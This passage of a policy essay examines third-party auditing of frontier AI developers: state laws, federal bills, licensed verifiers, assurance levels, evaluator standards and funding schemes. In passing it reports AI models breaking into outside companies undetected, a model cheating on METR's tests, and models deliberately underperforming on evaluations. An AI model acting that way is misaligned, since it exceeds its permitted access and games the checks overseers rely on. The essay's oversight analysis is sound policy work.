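| Whether affected people get a hearing | No role in the audit | The state can consult labour and consumer groups about the rules | No role |
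| Who checks the auditor | Nobody routinely | The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor | Nobody outside the company |

### Bills in Congress

Federal law could override some of these requirements. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented a draft called the Great American AI Act. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require third-party audits of frontier developers and override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in this area. It could therefore replace the Illinois audit before the first report appears. MLex reports that the bill had not advanced as of September 10.

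A developer can comply with Illinois's act by following federal rules, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the equivalent provisions in California and New York set no such condition. The White House accord does not meet this condition because it doesn't legally require an audit.

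The White House also promised a voluntary assessment scheme in an executive order in June. Critics complain that the administration has kept the details private, according to MLex. If they stay private, the public would have little basis for judging how strict the assessment behind a favourable result was.

### The argument over licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 both draw on the idea of licensing private organisations to check AI companies. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit run by Andrew Freedman, as the source of the California bill. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed a similar proposal with Jack Clark of Anthropic. In both versions, the government sets the level of safety AI developers must reach and licenses competing private organisations to check that developers reach it.

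Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This claim is too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, whose own security staff noticed suspicious activity. It fits Anthropic's case better, since nobody detected its models' break-ins at three outside companies when they happened. Freedman and Hadfield also argue that a steady market for verification would draw experts out of AI companies and give insurers a basis for pricing catastrophic risks. Few people do this work outside the companies, so such a market would have an advantage over relying on donations and goodwill.

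Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects competition to push licensed verifiers to work faster and charge less while applying the minimum rules. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares them to the credit-rating agencies that lost mortgage business if they refused a triple-A rating. Customers may not object, because a bank that buys a chatbot, for example, loses little from a lenient safety check if most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

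Scholl says developers who opted in under these proposals would get partial protection from lawsuits, so even an undemanding certificate would be valuable. The Hadfield-Clark version would let verifiers impose meaningful penalties on developers, but he says Fathom's would not. He also rejects random assignment as a solution, because verifiers who couldn't win clients by doing better work would have less reason to improve their methods.

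Scholl's objection depends on whether strictness costs a verifier more than the expected penalty for leniency. If a strict report carries a 30% chance of losing a client worth $3 million in future fees, strictness costs the verifier $900,000 on average. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000, so leniency might still be profitable for a verifier certain to receive a similar fine. Losing a licence could cost far more. If that loss would cost the verifier $20 million, leniency would become unprofitable once the state had more than a 4.5% chance of detecting it and withdrawing the licence.

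### How the signed laws answer the objection

California's power to end an IVO's designation could therefore strongly deter lenient audits if the state had a reasonable chance of discovering them. But SB 813 doesn't require anyone to repeat an IVO's work. Gujarat's pollution board had a similar power, but false readings were still common because hardly anyone checked them. AB 1405 makes registered auditors keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. Those records would help an investigator recheck an old audit after a complaint or an accident, but they don't give the state a regular way to find bad audits.

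California's SB 813 better addresses the concern about lawsuits. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't settle it. A weak certificate therefore helps a developer less than legal immunity would, though it might still help, because a court unfamiliar with AI could find a clean report persuasive.

The signed version also dropped much of the original design. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft describes a state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final law requires the agency to set criteria for the verifiers but doesn't set a safety level for AI models. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two honest IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer could then hire whichever one used the more favourable method. METR's results for GPT-5.6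 Sol also depended on the scoring rule.

Illinois does more to limit competition among auditors to offer the easiest audit. Developers must undergo a yearly audit and publish the auditor's methods along with the findings. If an auditor passes every client after reading a few documents, journalists and rival auditors can point this out, which might make its reports less useful to the companies that pay for them. Before 2008, published methods would have helped investors notice when a rating agency had relaxed its model.

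Illinois and California both ban fees that depend on the result, but that does little to address the problem Scholl describes, in which verifiers go easy on a client because they want it to come back next year. Neither state limits how long an auditor can keep a client or makes a company disclose disagreements with an auditor it replaces. The ban on financial interests doesn't help much either, because AB 1405 expressly allows reasonable pay for an audit, and an auditor who owns no shares in a developer can still depend on its fees.

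## Proposals for choosing, paying and grading auditors of AI developers

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for rules stricter than those in Illinois and California. In frontier AI auditing, as they define it, a third party uses deep and secure access to non-public information to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

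Very little outside work for AI developers has met that definition. METR rejected the word "audit" for its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that non-disclosure agreements covered the work, that METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and that it lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its software, its decisions and the models it uses only internally. A secret training run still uses chips, so an auditor who can account for a company's computing power may be able to detect a model the company has not disclosed.

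### Rules on independence

Under the proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit. Audit firms would keep auditing separate from consulting and disclose all financial and advisory ties. Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Contracts would follow standard terms, so a developer could no longer offer the work to whichever evaluator accepted the least access or the widest veto.

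An auditor should also avoid relying on one client for much of its income, which is difficult in such a small industry. An auditor paid equally by five frontier developers would get 20% of its fees from each. It would need seven equal clients to meet the 15% limit that other professions use, or ten to meet the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could earn the rest of their income from other kinds of client.

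If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as a sign that something may be wrong (an adverse inference). This would discourage companies from hiding problems by withholding records. Auditors may also fear lawsuits from developers far richer than themselves. The proposal would give auditors who follow good practice some legal protection, as long as this didn't leave victims with nobody to sue.

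Anthropic has voluntarily adopted part of this. The criteria in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) exclude evaluators that hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic decides who meets them.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels tell readers how far an audit relied on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What a reader may conclude from a clean report |
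|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, and some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem, assuming the company told the truth |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of logs, records of computing power, safety documents, and staff from several departments | The company did what it said in the areas examined, unless it set out to deceive |
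| 3, high | Several years | Everything inside all models, any decision or process, all relevant staff, and live monitoring data | The claims are very likely true, and any deception would have to be extremely sophisticated |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware, and sites that several separate teams can inspect unannounced | The claims hold even if the company is determined to cheat, unless it has found a completely new way to do so |

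An audit's level indicates how confident the auditor can be in its conclusions, not how well the company performed. A level 3 audit could conclude with great confidence that the safeguards are terrible. Companies may well obscure this distinction in their advertising, since "level 3" sounds like praise.

Lower-level audits can catch mistakes but are poor at catching lies, which is the main difference between them and higher-level audits. The more someone distrusts the company, the less a level 1 audit should persuade them. Suppose such an audit misses 40% of honest mistakes and 95% of lies. If nine in ten false claims are honest mistakes, its false-pass rate is about 46%, and a clean report is weak verification. If half are lies, the rate is about 68%, and a clean report only reassures.

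Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. METR used test results, observations of models already in use, internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Nearly all of this came from Anthropic. METR's later investigation of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up was closer to level 2 in length and access to records. But it covered only one subject, and METR didn't test the unreleased models itself.

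The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because evaluators can already do it. For the most advanced developers, it recommends level 2 as a near-term goal, since their models may be the most dangerous and the least understood. A level 2 audit also covers more than a single system and relies mainly on direct evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time, but thought these might become possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon.

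They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 about $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even a $5 million audit would cost them at most 1% of that. Money is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than access and the shortage of auditors.

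### Who pays for AVERI

Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that promotes these audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names its funders, who include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the venture firm Sympatico Ventures, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. No single donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models.

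Two of the other funders have a stake in the policies AVERI supports. California's law on independent verifiers came from Fathom, and the AI Underwriting Company has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. AVERI will run some pilot audits but doesn't plan to become a regular auditor. Its funding is a reason to be sceptical of its claims about how much auditing the world needs, but has less bearing on whether, for example, cooling-off periods are a good idea.

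### Minimum conditions for an evaluation

Evaluators have also tried to set terms themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum announced a standard for independent evaluations at its launch in December 2025. The forum's eight founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation:

- Payment can't depend on the result.
- Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
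- Evaluators choose their own methods, including what to measure, how to draw out a behaviour and what counts as failure.
- The agreement with the developer states how the evaluator can use its access and what it learns.
- The standard covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and constraints on publication.
- Evaluators often need at least 20 business days.

Whoever chooses an audit's methods could change its result completely. If OpenAI had been able to decide how METR scored cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, it could practically have determined the result. Information about a test's scope and access lets readers see how weak the test was, but doesn't make it stronger.

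Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one that specifies, for example, when auditors can see information about training and whether they should use company laptops.

A voluntary standard also leaves evaluators in a weak bargaining position, because if one insists on 20 days, the developer can hire another that accepts five. SecureBio accepted five days for OpenAI's Astra, even though it had helped to found the forum. The standard would have more force if all the leading evaluators refused to work for less, because developers would then have no credible alternative. It would have even more force if a law or a large customer required it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits at a stated level before they buy AI for health care or defence.

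Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default and give enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. Participants at a meeting described by UK AISI objected that details of a method can also help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the test without anyone publishing those details.

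### METR's proposals of October 2026

On October 14, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed its own. It wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Private interviews would change OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo the most, because OpenAI controls which employees Apollo's evaluators can talk to. But if only three engineers knew about a skipped test, a report that mentioned it would narrow the possible sources to those three, even if the interview was private. Evaluators would therefore need to use interviews mainly to find documents they could cite instead.

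Timely publication matters because a company that cannot veto a report can still delay it. An evaluator that has to wait six months for the company's comments may publish a warning about a model that customers have stopped using. A fixed deadline for comments would solve this if the evaluator could publish after it passed, even without a reply from the company.

METR's last proposal, openness about limits and redactions, is the easiest for developers to accept, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted versions of it. Such openness does little harm to a company with nothing to hide, and it is most useful to readers when a company has something to hide.

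### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditors, but they don't recommend any yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work. Each alternative would free auditors from one kind of dependence but introduce another.

**Pooled funds and levies.** Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum bring its founding members together to provide the first money. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes itself as an "industry-supported non-profit" and draws on its member firms' expertise. Evaluators would depend on developers as a group instead of the one they were testing, and all developers might prefer that nobody look too closely at a risk that could slow the whole industry.

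A member could also stop paying after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent this, as it does for the inspectors of financial auditors, and it could be small. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $50 million a year from a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, enough for about fifty level 2 audits at $1 million each. But if developers decided which evaluators got the money, evaluators would still have the same reason to please them.

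**Assignment by a third body.** An outside body could choose the auditor, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Suppose four of five qualified auditors are strict, with a false-pass rate of 10%, and one is lenient, with a rate of 90%. A company that knows which is which can choose the lenient one. If the outside body picks at random, the average false-pass rate is 26%. But developers would probably want the right to reject auditors who have conflicts of interest. If the company can reject two strict auditors, the average rises to about 37%. If it can reject all four, only the lenient one remains, and the company has in effect chosen its own auditor.

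Auditors would no longer need to please the company to be hired, but they would depend on the body that assigns the work. That body could favour friends or judge competence badly. With so few frontier evaluators, a random choice might also send a biology specialist to investigate a hacking incident, so the body would need separate lists for different subjects.

**Philanthropy.** Donations let METR operate without charging fees, but leave it dependent on donors, who can lose interest or money. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for a large field of evaluators. Donors also influence which dangers get attention. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, asked researchers to build tests for AI agents, and the British and American government institutes later used some of those tests to examine unreleased models. Donors who give because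 they fear a catastrophe may also prefer alarming results. That could push an evaluator to reject sound safety claims, whereas the usual worry is that evaluators will accept unsound ones.

**Insurers.** An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so Brundage and colleagues think it has a strong reason to want accurate audits. Auditors paid by insurers would care less about pleasing developers but would have to follow the insurers' priorities. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $500 million one, so it has little reason to pay an auditor to distinguish between them. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI from their coverage altogether. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance is better suited to the ordinary risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. Developers could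 also shop for an insurer with an undemanding auditor.

Government institutes that test AI don't need money from developers or donors. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has much less. Governments can also demand access that private evaluators have to negotiate. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed draft EU rules that could give the European Commission access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, along with every level of access that a developer gives its own employees.

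Public testers depend on politicians, who may want the AI industry to grow. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together nine countries and the EU. It now concentrates on the science of evaluation, partly to "support confident adoption" of AI. That science is useful, but a government that wants people to adopt a product isn't a neutral judge of it. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and worry about giving one institution too much power over AI.

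The best arrangement may combine several of these proposals. A levy could fund the audits, an outside body could assign them, and public testers could try to reproduce some of the results. A company would then have to influence all three to be sure of a lenient audit.

### A standards board for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues would give much of this work to a non-profit board modelled on the one that inspects American financial auditors. The new board would set standards, accredit AI auditors and examine their work, for example by having a second auditor with equal access repeat an audit. It could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. A government would give final approval to the standards, but the board would be private, so it could pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff.

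A board would also give auditors shared criteria, so a developer would gain less by looking for a lenient method. Under the proposal, the goals would stay the same but the methods would change often, because a test that is demanding today may be useless in a year.

Choosing the criteria takes more than technical knowledge. Brundage and colleagues include emotional dependence on chatbots and encouraging self-harm among the risks that auditors should cover. Engineers can measure how often a chatbot gives a certain answer, but users, their families and doctors know more about which answers do harm. They would need a continuing role, such as seats on the board and a way to ask it to reopen a standard, because consulting them only when the board first writes its standards would miss any harms that appear later.

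The paper calls for significant board representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and for funding from diverse sources. It also suggests letting several governments appoint and remove members, so that none can take control alone. This could make the board slow, since governments with different views on AI would have to agree on who audits it. A board without technical members would have to accept what developers told it about their own models. The Bangladesh Accord shared power more simply, by giving unions as many votes as brands and leaving the inspections to engineers.

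### Whether anyone can certify safety

All these proposals are meant to make auditors more honest and better informed. A sceptic can object that no auditor, however independent, knows how to establish that a frontier model is safe. If a test can't detect a danger, an honest evaluator is as likely to pass a dangerous model as a safe one, so a pass is no evidence that the danger is absent. An official certificate might then do harm by making people more confident than the science justifies.

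In a call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy warned that tests of dangerous abilities were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". According to UK AISI, participants at its meeting noted that evaluations don't always measure risk, and gave scores on public benchmarks as an example. Brundage and colleagues add that a model may have seen the questions in training or may underperform on purpose, that a benchmark may measure something other than what its name suggests, and that the results of attempts to break a safeguard depend on the attackers' skill.

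More access solves only some of these problems. Brundage and colleagues expect that even at level 3, auditors will remain uncertain about unknown weaknesses in the best available methods for making models behave as intended. The whole industry might share such a weakness, in which case changing the auditor or who pays for the audit would not reveal it.

But many of a developer's claims are about its own conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it promised, and auditors can check these without settling whether a model is safe. In the paper's example of a level 2 conclusion, the auditor has reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

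A compliance review would apply this approach to a developer's whole safety framework. The auditor would turn each commitment into a question with a factual answer, sample the decisions that the commitment covers, and compare test records, release dates and approvals. Suppose a company released 12 models in a year and skipped a required test for three of them. An auditor who examined six releases at random would have a 91% chance of finding at least one skipped test. If the company had skipped the test for only one model, the chance would be 50%. These odds hold only if the company cannot predict which releases will be examined and the auditor has a complete list of releases, including internal ones.

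These frameworks have enough in common for auditors to develop a shared method. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, surveys the components that developers' safety policies share. But Brundage and colleagues write that the frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and that companies' claims about their safeguards are often vague. A promise to test a model "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break. If auditors report only broken promises, developers have a reason to make vaguer ones. Auditors could discourage this by publishing a list of the commitments they found too vague to check.
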